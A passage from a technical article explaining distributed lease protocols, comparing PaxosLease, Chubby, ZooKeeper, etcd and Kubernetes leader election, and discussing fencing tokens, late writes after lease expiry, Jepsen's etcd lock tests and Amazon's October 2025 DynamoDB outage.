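| 2 | X and Y each receive two acceptances and become owner. | Their quarantine ends. They accept X's lease, then overwrite it with Y's. |
| 3 | Both leases end. | |

From time 2 to time 3 there are two owners, although no message was lost, every clock was accurate, and both acceptors completed their quarantine. An ordinary pause to reclaim memory could cause the delay between time 0 and time 1. If the acceptors had retained their promises to Y, they would have rejected X's lower ballot.

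Either of two corrections prevents this. If acceptors refused to replace an unexpired lease, they would reject Y at time 2. If the proposers had set their deadlines when they sent their Prepare messages, those deadlines would have fallen at time 2, too early for either proposer to become owner.

The earlier deadline is not always enough. In a second example with three acceptors, one accepts X's lease and then overwrites it with Y's. Y becomes the holder and renews. Meanwhile, another acceptor that had promised to reject X's ballot has crashed and lost that promise. After its quarantine, it accepts a delayed request from X. X now has a majority, because the first acceptor's reply still counts even though its record of X's lease was overwritten. If acceptors refuse to overwrite leases, only one party holds the lease in this example also.

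The refusal rule means the protocol can get temporarily stuck on a split vote. Trencseni and colleagues gave overwriting as the reason their original protocol could not. Now that acceptors refuse to overwrite, one acceptor can end up with a lease for X and another with a lease for Y, and if there are only three acceptors, neither proposer can get a majority until a timer runs out. The two rounds make such a split less likely than in the simple vote, and it cannot last longer than D_A. That seems a good tradeoff for a protocol whose purpose is to prevent two owners.

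### What the audit of Keyspace and ScalienDB found

Trencséni also compared the final public versions of Keyspace (2011) and ScalienDB (2013) with the corrected protocol and found that both overwrote leases and started the proposer's timer late, as the 2012 pseudocode did. A separate two-second limit incidentally gave some protection. If an attempt had not succeeded by then, the proposer abandoned it and tried again, which normally discarded old replies before they could do harm.

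But each program handled its timers and network messages in a single loop. After a delay, it could process old replies before handling the expired two-second timer. Model checking showed that, with the programs' actual settings, this could produce two owners even if only one of three acceptors crashed.

Both programs also had a fault that did not depend on such a delay. They treated any lease in their own name as permission to proceed, even if it came from an attempt they had abandoned. If X gave up on an attempt and Y then acquired the lease, a late Accept message from X could overwrite Y's lease at the acceptors. On its next attempt, X would find the lease in its own name and proceed. The model for this case had two acceptors that crashed independently of the proposers. In the real programs, each computer acted as both proposer and acceptor, and Trencséni did not establish whether the fault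 could occur with two such computers.

Some of the other faults were ordinary programming mistakes:

- Both programs timed leases by the time of day. ScalienDB corrected its clock after backward jumps but not forward ones, and Keyspace corrected neither. The operating systems they ran on already provided monotonic clocks.
- Both counted replies without checking which acceptor had sent them. If the network had delivered one reply twice, it would have counted as two votes. The model checker needed no crash to get two owners this way. The programs avoided it only because their network connections did not deliver a reply twice.
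- Both read the clock once to check that a lease had not expired and again to calculate how much time was left. If the lease expired between the two readings, the result was negative, but the programs stored it as a number that could not be negative. It became an enormous positive number, and the proposer took up a lease that had already ended.

Trencséni read the source code and used models to support his reading, but he did not reproduce the failures on the programs themselves. He had helped write both databases, so he was auditing his own work.

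### How far the search and the proofs go

The completed searches of the corrected protocol found no state with two owners. The recorded runs explored more than five billion distinct states in total, but they covered only very small systems, with at most two proposers, three acceptors, three ballots and one restart per proposer, over at most three units of time. They also limited how many messages could be in transit at once, and almost all assumed that no messages were lost.

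Trencséni stopped two broader searches before they finished, after 3.9 and 4.5 billion states. These searches combined crashes with renewal or with early release in a system of two proposers and three acceptors. Neither had reached a violation, but both were still reaching new states. For these combinations, the completed searches followed only the kinds of event sequence that had broken the 2012 version.

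Some of the largest completed runs may also have missed states. To save memory, the model checker identifies each state by a 64-bit number, and if two states share a number it skips one of them. For three of these runs, its more cautious estimate of the chance of a missed state was 20% or higher.

The searches are more conclusive where they found a failure, since one example is enough to prove that a failure is possible. In the settings tested, a quarantine equal to D_P passed, but one that was one unit shorter produced two owners, so the quarantine could not be any shorter.

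Trencséni used a proof checker to verify six facts about arithmetic, including the drift inequality and the claim that the quarantine outlasts every attempt made before the crash. He did not use it to prove that there is never more than one holder, so a system with five acceptors, for example, depends on the written argument about overlapping majorities. Large language models produced much of the specification, the proofs and the audit under his direction, and he reviewed their output line by line. The model checker and proof checker can verify the formal parts regardless of who wrote them, but they cannot check whether the model matches the old programs.

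### Proving the program itself

Sharma, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Grove*, had already produced machine-checked proofs about working programs that use leases. Grove is a library for proving that distributed programs written in Go meet their specifications. They describe it as the first to handle time-based leases together with crashes, unreliable networks and changes in the set of servers. A completed proof covers runs of any length, whereas a model checker covers only the small cases it has explored.

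The main example was vKV, a database that stores values under names and keeps copies on several servers. A configuration service decides which servers belong to the current group and gives each group a number, called an epoch. Each server holds a lease of about a second, during which the service may not change the epoch. While the lease lasts, any of the servers can answer a read without asking the others, because no new group can have accepted writes that the server has not seen.

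The proof treats the right to change the epoch as something only one part of the system can own at a time. The configuration service gives up this right when it grants a lease and regains it only after the lease expires. Until then, the servers can rely on the epoch staying the same. The service may extend a lease but never shorten it. If code moved the expiry time earlier, data could change while a client was still relying on it, and the proof could not be completed.

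Using these rules, Sharma and colleagues proved that vKV's reads and writes are linearizable even if servers crash and restart, messages go missing, or an operator replaces the servers. The proof took about 28,000 lines of specification and proof for about 2,400 lines of code. vKV was also fast enough to be realistic, handling 67% to 73% as many requests per second on a single processor core as Redis, a widely used database of the same type.

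This is stronger evidence than exists for PaxosLease, but it concerns a different protocol and relies on a stronger assumption about clocks. According to the extended version of *Grove* (2023), every machine must be able to get a time range that is certain to contain the true time, and for vKV this range must be well under a second or so. PaxosLease needs only a bound on how fast or slow each clock runs. The Grove proofs also assume that 170 lines of network and file-handling code work correctly.

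Neither project proved liveness, so a system that never granted a lease would satisfy the guarantees of both. In vKV, a process that pauses after checking its lease cannot make a read incorrect, because the read counts as having taken place at the moment of the check. Trencséni, however, lists as a limitation that a suspended owner may resume after its lease expires and keep acting.

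## How do Chubby, ZooKeeper and etcd renew and end leases?

PaxosLease keeps its leases only in memory, so the holder loses its lease if a majority of the acceptors restart at once. That does little harm where another machine can take over with little work. Google built its lock service, Chubby, for programs that may hold a lock for hours or days, such as the master server of a large file system. Burrows explains that moving such a lock to another program can require a lot of recovery work, so the failure of a lock server should not cause any program to lose its lock. Chubby therefore records each lock in a small database and uses consensus to copy the database to all its servers. If one server fails, the others still have a record of which program holds each lock.

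ZooKeeper and etcd, two widely used open-source services, also keep such records in a replicated database. A program using one of these services doesn't have to run a consensus protocol itself. Even if only one copy of the program survives, it can take a lock safely, because only the lock servers need a majority. Before Chubby, most of Google's systems used improvised methods to choose a master when duplicated work was harmless, and relied on a human operator when it could cause harm.

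In Chubby and etcd, one server at a time counts down the leases in its own memory. The database normally does not record how much time each lease has left, so when another server takes over, it has to assume that every lease might have a full term remaining.

### The master's lease and the client's lease

Chubby uses leases at two levels. At the first, the servers elect one of themselves as master, and a majority promise not to elect a different one for a few seconds. This promise is the master lease, and the servers keep renewing it as long as the master wins a majority of their votes. No other master can exist during the lease, so the master answers reads from its own copy of the database without asking the other servers.

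The second is between the master and each client, a program that uses Chubby's software library. When a client first contacts the master, it opens a session, and the master grants one lease on the whole session. The client's locks, open files and cached data remain valid as long as the session does. A client with three locks and 200 cached files therefore renews one lease instead of 203, which saves even more messages than the grouped renewals that Gray simulated.

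Chubby's master can lose its lease, for example by crashing, without any client losing its session. Most of Chubby's more complicated mechanisms exist to make that possible.

### A renewal that waits for its answer

A Chubby client renews its session by sending the master a KeepAlive call. The master usually holds back its reply until the client's current lease is close to expiring, then extends the lease, by 12 seconds by default, and replies. The client immediately sends another KeepAlive, so one of its calls is almost always waiting at the master.

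The waiting call lets the master contact the client at any time. If someone wants to change a file that the client has cached, the master replies early and tells the client to discard its copy. The client acknowledges this by sending its next KeepAlive. As in Gray and Cheriton's protocol, the change waits until every client that might have a copy has responded or lost its lease. In Chubby, however, a client cannot renew its session without acknowledging the notice. A write can take tens of seconds if a client that cached the file has recently failed.

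Chubby's master may extend a lease by any amount but may never shorten one. When it is overloaded, it can raise the extension from 12 seconds to about 60, which cuts the number of renewals by a factor of five. Renewal calls, named KeepAlives, made up 93% of the calls in one typical installation with 22,000 directly connected clients. But a client that crashes just after a 60-second renewal keeps its locks for a minute.

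### What the client does when no reply comes

A Chubby client times the lease on its own clock. As in Gray and Cheriton's scheme, it allows for the time the master's reply spent in transit and for differences in clock speed. Chubby requires the master's clock to run faster than the client's by at most a known factor.

If the client's timer runs out before a reply arrives, the session is in what Burrows calls jeopardy. The Chubby library empties and disables its cache, blocks the program's calls to Chubby, and sends a "jeopardy" event so the program can suspend its own work. The library then keeps trying to reach a master during a grace period, 45 seconds by default. If a KeepAlive succeeds in that time, the library turns the cache back on and sends a "safe" event. Otherwise it treats the session as over, returns errors for the blocked calls and sends an "expired" event.

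A client in jeopardy cannot tell whether the master has crashed or the link to it is broken, just as a server cannot tell why a client has gone silent. The difference matters for the client's locks because after a crash, no master is counting down the session. Burrows points out that stopping the count is legitimate because it has the same effect as extending the lease.

If only the link is broken, the master's timer keeps running, and the master ends the session shortly after the client's own timer runs out. Another client may then obtain the lock while the first is still in its grace period, although Chubby can delay this by up to a minute. The grace period is only how long the client waits before it abandons the session, and it does not extend the client's right to the lock. A program that keeps writing to a file server during that time may be writing at the same time as a new lock holder.

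### How a new master takes over

Burrows lists nine steps that a newly elected master follows:

1. It picks a new epoch number, which clients must include in every call. It rejects calls with older numbers, so it cannot act on an old message meant for a previous master, even one that ran on the same machine.
2. It answers clients that ask which server is the master, but does not yet handle anything to do with sessions.
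3. It loads the sessions and locks from the database, and extends each session's lease to the longest that the previous master might have granted.
4. It begins accepting KeepAlives, but no other session requests.
5. It sends every session a failover event. Clients empty their caches, since they may have missed a notice to discard something, and warn their programs that other events may have been lost.
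6. It waits until each session has acknowledged the event or expired.
7. It accepts all requests.
8. If a client uses a handle (its reference to an open file) from before the failover, the master recreates its own record of that handle. If the client closes the handle, the master makes a note of that, so that a delayed message cannot reopen it.
9. After a minute or so, it deletes ephemeral files that no client has open. These are files meant to exist only while some client is using them, so other programs can treat such a file as a sign that the client is alive.

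Whether a session survives depends mainly on how long the election takes. In the example below, a client renews its session at time 0 for the next 12 seconds, and the master crashes 2 seconds after the renewal. The times ignore message delays and the allowance for clock error.

| Time in seconds | New master elected at 20 seconds | New master elected at 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The client renews its lease until 12. | The client renews its lease until 12. |
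| 2 | The master crashes and the countdown stops. | The master crashes and the countdown stops. |
| 12 | The client's timer runs out. It blocks calls and starts a grace period that ends at 57. | The client's timer runs out. It blocks calls and starts a grace period that ends at 57. |
| 20 | The new master gives the session a lease until 32. It rejects the client's first KeepAlive, which has the old epoch number, and accepts the second. The program gets a "safe" event. | There is still no master. |
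| 32 | Every session has now either acknowledged the failover or expired, so the master accepts all requests. | There is still no master. |
| 57 | The session continues as normal. | The grace period ends. The client abandons the session, and its blocked calls fail. |
| 60 | The session continues as normal. | The new master loads the abandoned session and its lock, and gives the session a lease until 72. |
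| 72 | The session continues as normal. | The session expires at the master, which can then free the lock. |

In the first case, the program is only delayed. In the second, the client gives up its lock at 57 seconds, although no other client could have taken it before 72 seconds. If the election had finished at eight seconds, the client could have reached the new master before its timer ran out, and its session would not have been in jeopardy.

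With the default settings, a session can survive about 45 seconds without a master, plus whatever was left of the client's lease when the old master failed. That was enough for most of the failures Google recorded. Burrows mentions two elections that took four and six seconds, and others that took as long as 30. A sample covering 700 days of operation across several installations included 61 outages, 52 of which lasted less than 30 seconds. Network maintenance or suspected network faults caused six of the nine longer ones.

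Many developers made their programs crash when Chubby sent a failover event, although the programs only needed to check for changes they might have missed. In one system with hundreds of machines, every election of a new Chubby master started a recovery procedure that took tens of minutes.

Google later changed how Chubby sessions survive a failover. Saving each session when it began had overloaded the database whenever thousands of processes started together. At first, the engineers delayed saving a session until it took a lock or changed something. A new master might then have no record of some sessions that had only read data, so it could allow a file to change while one of those clients was still using an old cached copy.

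Under the revised design, Chubby does not save sessions. A new master recreates them as clients contact it and waits for the longest possible lease to run out, much as Gray and Cheriton's file server delayed writes after a restart. The wait makes little difference in practice because the master usually had to wait just as long under the old design. In a large installation, at least one client almost always fails to check in.

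### ZooKeeper and the disconnected client

*ZooKeeper* (Hunt, Konar and colleagues, 2010) describes a coordination service from Yahoo that stores small pieces of data in a tree of named nodes, much like a file system. An ephemeral node lasts only as long as the session of the client that created it. Clients can build a simple lock by agreeing on a name, and whichever client creates an ephemeral node with that name holds the lock. The others cannot create a node with the same name until the first is gone, but they can ask ZooKeeper to notify them when it is.

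A ZooKeeper session is a lease with a timeout that the client and server negotiate. According to Apache's *ZooKeeper Programmer's Guide*, the timeout must be between 2 and 20 times the server's "tick", a unit of time that an administrator sets. With a two-second tick, the timeout can be 4 to 40 seconds. Any request from the client keeps the session alive. If the client has nothing to request, its library sends a short PING message, early enough to leave time to find another server if no answer comes.

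Chubby's clients all connect to the master, but a ZooKeeper client can connect to any server and move to another without losing its session. It identifies itself with a session number and a password that every server can check. This requires the servers to share a record of each session, so a quorum has to confirm whenever a client opens or closes one. In large installations this became a bottleneck, and ZooKeeper now has an optional kind of session that uses fewer resources and exists on only one server. Such a session cannot have ephemeral nodes unless ZooKeeper first upgrades it to an ordinary one, because the lead server has to track a session to delete its ephemeral nodes when it ends.

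The servers alone decide when a session has expired. MIT's *ZooKeeper FAQ* explains that the leader among them ends the session and deletes its ephemeral nodes. Suppose a client with a nine-second timeout holds a lock and loses its connection:

1. The client's library reports that it is disconnected and starts trying other servers.
2. If it reaches one within the nine seconds, the session continues and the client still has its lock.
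3. If the servers receive nothing from the client for nine seconds, they end the session, delete the node that represents the lock, and notify any clients that are watching that node. One of them can now take the lock.
4. The first client receives none of these messages. Its library goes on reporting that it is disconnected, whether that lasts ten seconds or an hour.
5. When the client finally reaches a server, it receives a "session expired" notice.

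Between the first step and the last, a client can't tell from the information it receives whether its session has ended. By the time it receives the expiration notice, its ephemeral nodes are already gone, according to the Apache ZooKeeper issue *clarify client vs. server view of session expiration event*.

A ZooKeeper client could keep a cautious timer, as Chubby's client does, counting from when it sent the last message that a server answered. ZooKeeper's own library leaves this to the programmer. The documentation for Apache Curator, a popular library that adds ready-made locks to the ZooKeeper client, advises programmers to treat every lock as temporarily lost as soon as the connection is suspended.

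Curator also uses a timer to estimate when a session has expired, but it can report the expiry too late. According to Apache Curator's *Tech Note 14*, a server closes the connection if it receives no heartbeat for two-thirds of the session timeout. Curator starts its timer only after that and runs it for the full timeout. In the nine-second example, the connection would close at six seconds and Curator would report the session as lost at 15, although the servers could have given the lock to someone else at nine. A program that stops work as soon as the connection is suspended has about three seconds to spare, while one that waits for Curator to report a lost session may stop six seconds too late.

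### Leases as separate objects in etcd

In Chubby and ZooKeeper, a client gets a lease by opening a session. In etcd, a database that stores values under named keys, a lease is a separate object with its own ID. In an example from etcd's guide *How to create lease*, a user requests a 300-second lease, stores a value under the key "sample" and attaches the key to the lease. The user can then keep the lease alive, revoke it early, or let it expire.

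When a lease expires or a client revokes it, etcd deletes every key attached to it. Many keys can share a lease, but each key can have only one. etcd records each deletion in its history, so programs watching the keys receive a notification, as they do for any other change.

To take a lock, each competing client creates a key attached to its own lease. etcd increases a counter, the revision, with every change to its database, and stores with each key the revision at which a client created it. The client whose key has the lowest creation revision holds the lock, and the others wait. If the holder crashes, its lease expires, etcd deletes its key, and the next client gets the lock. But Jepsen's *etcd 3.4.3* (2020) found that these locks cannot guarantee that only one client acts at a time.

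The term an etcd client requests is advisory, and the server chooses the actual one. *lease* (2026), the documentation for etcd's server code, states that a lease lasts for at least its term.

To renew a lease, a client sends keep-alive messages over a persistent connection, and each reply gives the new time remaining. The standard client library can send these messages automatically and indefinitely, and it continues even if the program has stopped reading the replies. A stuck program can therefore keep its lock as long as the library keeps running.

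In etcd, only the current leader counts down leases. A server that loses the leadership sets every lease in its own copy to never expire, so that it doesn't end one by mistake. A newly elected leader gives every lease its full term again, plus an extra allowance, so a one-hour lease with five minutes left gets at least another hour. A new Chubby master protects lease holders by making the same cautious assumption.

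With a ten-second lease on a lock, the extra wait is short. Long leases are more of a problem, because a lease never expires if a new election always happens before its term runs out. An entry in Red Hat's issue tracker describes how this could bring down a system. Kubernetes, which runs programs across large groups of machines, keeps its data in etcd, including many short-lived records of recent events. If the leader changes, old event records stay in the database longer than intended. Programs that read all the events then need more memory and processing power. The extra load can destabilize etcd and cause another election, which resets the leases again.

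Lease checkpointing addresses this by having the leader regularly send the other servers the time remaining on each lease, so that a new leader can continue from roughly the same point. A second option saves these times to disk. etcd's *Feature Gates* documentation for version 3.7 lists both as experimental and off by default, and recommends experimental features only for short-lived test systems.

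### How Kubernetes elects a leader

Kubernetes runs several copies of some of its own components so that one can take over if another fails, but only one copy should be active at a time. For example, the copies of the controller manager, which creates and removes programs to match what users have asked for, elect a leader through a record called a Lease. The record contains the leader's name, the length of the lease, the time of the last renewal and the number of times the leader has changed.

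Kubernetes stores this record in etcd, but it is not an etcd lease. Nothing deletes it when it expires, and no server counts it down. The candidates time one another instead. The current defaults, from Kubernetes' *kube-controller-manager* for version 1.36, are a lease of 15 seconds, a renewal deadline of 10 seconds and an interval of 2 seconds between attempts. The source code, Kubernetes' *leaderelection.go* (2015), uses them as follows:

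1. Each candidate reads the record about every two seconds. If the record has changed since the last reading, the candidate notes the time on its own clock.
2. While the record names another leader, the candidate waits until it has seen no change for 15 seconds.
3. It then writes its own name in the record and adds one to the count of leadership changes. Two candidates may try this at the same moment, but as a forum discussion, *Trying to understand Lease Lock*, explains, both are trying to replace the same version of the record, so only the first write succeeds.
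4. The leader updates the record about every two seconds. If it cannot do so for 10 seconds, it stops acting as leader.

Candidates check only whether the record has changed and never compare its renewal time with their own clocks. The machines' time-of-day clocks can therefore differ by any amount, as in PaxosLease, but a newly started candidate must wait 15 seconds after it first reads the record, even if the leader died an hour ago.

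Clocks that run at different speeds can still cause trouble. The documentation's rule of thumb is that the system tolerates a ratio of clock speeds equal to the lease length divided by the renewal deadline. The defaults give 15 / 10 = 1.5, so a candidate's clock could run up to one and a half times as fast as the leader's. This overstates the tolerance, because in the code the leader starts its 10-second count when it next tries to renew, about two seconds after its last success. It therefore gives up about 12 seconds after that success, and the ratio is closer to 15 / 12 = 1.25. This 25% margin is still far larger than the 2% needed for clocks with an error of 1%.

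Even so, the documentation for this code, Kubernetes' *leaderelection* (2024), warns in its first paragraph that the code "does not guarantee that only one client is acting as a leader". When a leader fails to renew in time, the library signals the program to stop, but it cannot ensure that the program has stopped before another leader takes over. The library also includes a health check for leaders that should have exited but have not, perhaps because two parts of the program are each waiting for the other. The check reports the program as unhealthy so that the system can shut it down.

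A leader that shuts down in an orderly way can release its lease early so that its successor doesn't have to wait. The Kubernetes scheduler already does this, according to the proposal *KEP-5366*. For the controller manager, early release is experimental and off by default in Kubernetes 1.36. The main danger is that the old leader may release the lease while some of its work is still running, in which case two processes may act at once even if every clock is accurate.

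Kubernetes also uses Lease objects for heartbeats. Each machine regularly updates its own Lease, and if the updates stop for 50 seconds, the controller manager marks the machine as unhealthy. No other machine tries to take over that Lease, so despite its name it serves only to detect failures.

### How the four systems compare

The last column of the table gives the number that each system could supply as a fencing token. A fencing token increases with each new grant of the lease. The holder sends it with every request, so that the store or device the lease is meant to protect can reject requests from earlier holders.

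| System | Who times the lease | What a cut-off client sees | What disappears at expiry | Possible fencing token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chubby | The master, with a more cautious timer at the client | "Jeopardy", then "expired" after a 45-second grace period | The session and its locks, and later any ephemeral files that nobody has open | The lock's generation number, which rises each time the lock goes from free to held |
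| ZooKeeper | The servers | "Disconnected" until it reaches a server again | The session's ephemeral nodes | The transaction number from when the client created its node |
| etcd | The leader | No replies to its renewals | All keys attached to the lease | The creation revision of the client's key |
| Kubernetes leader election | Each candidate, from the last change it saw, and the leader by its own deadline | Failed renewals, then an instruction to stop leading | Nothing, because the next leader overwrites the record | The count of leadership changes |

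Of the four, only Chubby packages this number for other servers to check. A client can request a sequencer, a short string containing the lock's name and generation number, and pass it to those servers. In ZooKeeper and etcd, the programmer has to read the number and add it to each request. Both services number every change to the whole database in one sequence, so successive holders of a lock might get 4,071 and 4,388. The gap doesn't matter as long as the later holder has the higher number.

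The count in a Kubernetes Lease is less dependable. If someone deletes the Lease object, the next candidate creates a new one and the count restarts from zero. A storage server that had already accepted requests numbered 12 would then reject the rightful leader's requests.

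## Why can a holder still act after its lease has expired?

A lock service decides who may hold a lease, but it usually takes no part in the work the lease is meant to protect. A program that takes a Chubby lock before changing a file on a file server sends its changes directly to that server. Burrows describes Chubby's locks as advisory, meaning that they conflict only with other attempts to take the same lock, so a client without the lock can still change the file. Google chose this design partly because the locks often protected data that other services stored, and enforcing the locks would have required extensive changes to those services.

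Gray and Cheriton's file server could hold back a conflicting write because it both granted the leases and carried out the writes. When separate machines do these two jobs, the holder has to stop writing before its lease expires, and even a holder with a perfectly accurate clock may fail to.

### A write that comes too late

*How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes a common code pattern that is unsafe even with a perfect lock service. The program takes a lock, reads a file, works out the new contents, writes them back and releases the lock.

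Suppose the file contains a shop's stock count, which starts at 20. Program A has to record three sales and program B five, so the count should end at 12. The lease lasts ten seconds. The clocks are accurate to 0.1%, so the lock service waits 10.02 seconds before granting the lease to another program.

| Seconds | Program A | Lock service | Program B | Count in the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gets the lease | Starts counting 10.02 seconds | | 20 |
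| 1 | Reads 20 and works out 17 | | | 20 |
| 2 | Checks its clock and finds eight seconds left. The operating system then pauses it. | | | 20 |
| 10.02 | Still paused | Treats A's lease as over | | 20 |
| 11 | Still paused | Grants the lease to B | Gets the lease | 20 |
| 12 | Still paused | | Reads 20 and works out 15 | 20 |
| 13 | Still paused | | Writes 15 | 15 |
| 14 | Resumes and writes 17 | | | 17 |

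B's five sales have disappeared, although B and the lock service worked correctly and A's check at two seconds was correct too. Nothing in A ran during the pause, so when A resumes it cannot tell that twelve seconds have passed. The write was the next instruction after the check, so A writes immediately. A timer set to stop A at ten seconds would not reliably prevent this, because the pause also stops the code that responds to the timer.

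### Why another check does not help

A holder can still write after its lease has expired even if it checks the lease immediately beforehand. The check and the write are separate steps, and Kleppmann points out that a pause can begin between them.

Checking the lease closer to the write makes the fault rarer. If A writes one millisecond after checking instead of one second after, a harmful pause has a thousandth as much time in which to begin. A could also refuse to start a write with less than five seconds left on its lease, so that only pauses longer than five seconds matter. Removing the fault entirely requires checking and writing in a single step, which only the machine that stores the file can do. That machine can use fencing tokens for the check.

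Reads are easier to protect than writes because a read can count as having happened when the lease is checked, as in vKV. A write changes the file only when it arrives, which may be long after the check.

### How long a pause can last

A pause is harmful only if it lasts longer than the time left on the lease. If a holder renews a ten-second lease after seven seconds, and every renewal succeeds immediately, it always has at least three seconds left. Most pauses are much shorter than that, but some are not. Kleppmann lists most of the causes below, and Trencséni mentions suspended and migrated machines.

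| Cause | What happens | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Garbage collection | The software that runs the program stops it to reclaim unused memory. | Usually a short time, but sometimes several minutes |
| Page fault | The program needs data that the operating system must first load from disk. | Usually milliseconds, but occasionally seconds if the disk is reorganizing its storage |
| Competition for the processor | Other programs are using the machine's processors. | Usually milliseconds, but longer on an overloaded machine |
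| Stop signal | Somebody tells the operating system to halt the program, perhaps by accident. | Until somebody tells it to continue |
| Suspended or migrated virtual machine | The host halts the whole virtual machine, perhaps to move it to another computer. | Until the host resumes it |

A pause of several minutes would outlast the default lease in Chubby (12 seconds) or Kubernetes leader election (15 seconds). A ten-minute lease would usually outlast the pause, but a crashed holder could block all other clients for ten minutes.

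Using a programming language without garbage collection removes only one of these causes. A page fault can also take longer than expected, because a cloud server's "disk" may be on another machine. Reading a variable can then require a request over a busy network.

A lease check can also be wrong after a machine has been suspended. Linux's standard monotonic clock, for example, does not advance during suspension, so a program that resumes after an hour may calculate that its ten-second lease has eight seconds left.

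Kleppmann reports that HBase, an open-source database that runs across many machines, used to have this problem, and cites a 2013 conference talk by Enis Söztutar. He does not describe a particular incident or say how much data it damaged, so the example shows that the fault existed in widely used software but not how often it did harm.

### A late request without any pause

The same damage can occur even when the holder stops on time. Burrows describes a process that sends a request while holding a lock and then fails. Another process takes the lock and does some work before the first request arrives. The server may then act on that request without the protection of the lock, and perhaps on inconsistent data.

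In the stock example, suppose A sends its write at nine seconds, while its lease is still valid, and stops work at ten. If the network delays the write until 14 seconds, it overwrites B's count just as before. Better timekeeping at A would not prevent this, because A followed every rule and cannot recall a message it has already sent.

Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds. GitHub's *Downtime last Saturday* (2012) describes the outage, which happened on 22 December 2012 during a planned software update to the company's aggregation switches, as one of the worst in GitHub's history. Peter Bailis and Kyle Kingsbury's survey of network failures, quoted in *The Network is Reliable* (2014), describes a 90-second partition. File servers that were supposed to take over from one another declared each other dead and sent each other shutdown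 commands, which the partition delayed.

A receiver can't always tell a delayed packet from a partition. Network software commonly resends data until it gets an acknowledgement, so a message first sent at the start of a short partition can arrive after the link recovers. By then, the reason for sending it may no longer apply.

Chubby reduces this risk with a lock-delay. If a holder fails or becomes unreachable, the lock service keeps other clients from taking the lock for an extra period of up to one minute, set by the client. The limit prevents a faulty client from making a lock unavailable indefinitely. Suppose a client with a one-minute lock-delay has 12 seconds left on its lease when it sends a write and loses contact. Another client could take the lock after about 72 seconds, so a write delayed for 90 seconds could still arrive after the lock has a new holder. Burrows calls the mechanism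 imperfect and recommends it for servers that cannot check a sequencer.

### What the lock service still guarantees

If the clocks stay within their assumed limits, a correct lock service never has two valid leases on the same resource at the same time. This was true throughout both versions of the stock example. PaxosLease also guarantees at most one active holder, but a holder counts as active only until its deadline. At 14 seconds A is no longer active, but its write still changes the file.

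The guarantee therefore covers who has permission to act, not when their requests take effect. A late write from A may arrive after B has finished, or between two writes that B meant to keep together. B may also find A's work unfinished. If A had to change two files and its lease expired after the first change, B would find one new file and one old one, even if A never wrote again.

### How often etcd's locks failed under test

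Jepsen, which tests databases by deliberately causing faults, measured how many updates could be lost when lock holders overlap. It ran etcd 3.4.3 on clusters of five servers. In one test, five processes used an etcd lock to take turns adding numbers to a set in the test program's memory, outside etcd. Each process read the set, waited about a second, and wrote it back with one more number. If two processes overlapped, one could erase the other's addition.

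In a test of etcd locks with two-second leases and process pauses every five seconds, about 18% of acknowledged updates were lost. According to the test design, the paused processes were servers in the etcd cluster, not the programs holding the locks. A holder can therefore cause damage without being paused, if it keeps working after its lease has expired.

Leases of one, two or three seconds generally failed within a few minutes even when Jepsen caused no faults. Part of the reason was a bug in etcd. A client could lose its lease while waiting for a lock, but when the lock became free, the server did not check the lease again before reporting that the client had the lock. This was an error in the lock service itself, unlike the late writes described above.

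Jepsen did not determine how much of the 18% came from this bug. The test conditions were also severe, because updates took half as long as the lease and pauses were frequent. The figure shows the damage can be large, but it is a poor guide to how often a system with longer leases would lose data.

Another version of Jepsen's test kept the set inside etcd. Each write was a transaction that took effect only if the key representing the lock still existed, so etcd checked the lock and made the change in one step. This kept the updates in the test from interfering with one another.

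### What etcd's documentation says now

Before the test, etcd's developers had presented the lock as a general tool. According to Jepsen, the announcement of version 3.2 described using it to control changes to a file on disk, and one maintainer wrote that users could protect any resource they wanted with it.

The etcd team, which had asked for the analysis, responded that it had fixed the bug and agreed that its example of how to use locks was misleading. It explained that the lock safely excludes other clients only for data inside etcd, and only when transactions check revision numbers. Otherwise, a paused or disconnected holder might use a resource at the same time as its successor. etcd's code repository now includes the team's demonstration of the problem, with one program acting as the client and another as the storage server.

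etcd's current documentation warns that its lock functions cannot provide mutual exclusion by themselves and are called locks for historical reasons. They can protect an outside resource only if that resource checks version numbers itself. According to the documentation, leases are still useful for reducing the number of requests that fail those checks. If most clients wait their turn, fewer do work that the resource then rejects.

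Separate client and server clocks, the main cause given in the warning, are only part of the problem. Jepsen concluded that several processes could hold an etcd lock at once even with perfectly synchronized clocks.

Other parts of the documentation are less careful. The page that contains the warning also lists "safe distributed shared locks" among etcd's improvements over ZooKeeper. etcd's *How to create locks* says that a lock will be held until the user terminates etcdctl, the command-line tool that took it, but does not mention that the lease might expire first.

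### A stale check in Amazon's October 2025 outage

The gap between a check and a later write can also cause trouble when the worker has a valid lock. On 19 and 20 October 2025, customers could not make new connections to Amazon's DynamoDB database service in its Northern Virginia region for almost three hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the software that maintained the service's DNS records. One component, the planner, regularly produced new plans for these records. Three copies of another component, the enactor, worked independently to apply them:

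1. One enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied. It made this check only once, before it started.
2. The enactor then fell far behind while the planner produced many newer plans.
3. A second enactor applied one of the newest plans and began deleting very old ones.
4. The first enactor applied its old plan to the region's main address, overwriting the newer plan.
5. The second enactor's clean-up deleted the old plan, and with it every IP address for that name.

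The deletion also left the records in a state that the enactors could not repair, so engineers had to intervene.

This was not a lease failure, although the sequence resembles the stock example. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, explained the locking in a conference talk, transcribed in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The enactors did use locks with expiry times. Each lock was a text record in Route 53, Amazon's DNS service, and contained the holder's name and a time. To make a change, an enactor deleted its lock record and created it again in the same transaction as the DNS update. If another enactor had taken the lock in the meantime, the deletion would fail and Route 53 would make none of the changes.

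This closed the gap between checking the lock and using it. The first enactor was late because it had failed to get the lock several times in a row and had waited before each new attempt. It finally got the lock and, as the rightful holder, installed an outdated plan. Howard said locking was not the problem.

A fencing token based on the lock would not have stopped the overwrite either, because the late enactor was the most recent to acquire the lock. The comparison between the two plans was stale, and to catch that, the system would have had to compare their ages again as part of the update.

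The lock contributed indirectly, since waiting for it caused the delay. Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) lists the lock as one of five reliability mechanisms whose interaction led to the outage. Amazon had no formal model of this system beforehand. Engineers built one afterwards and found that changes made after the original design had introduced the fault. A model from the design stage would therefore have revealed the fault only if they had kept it up to date.

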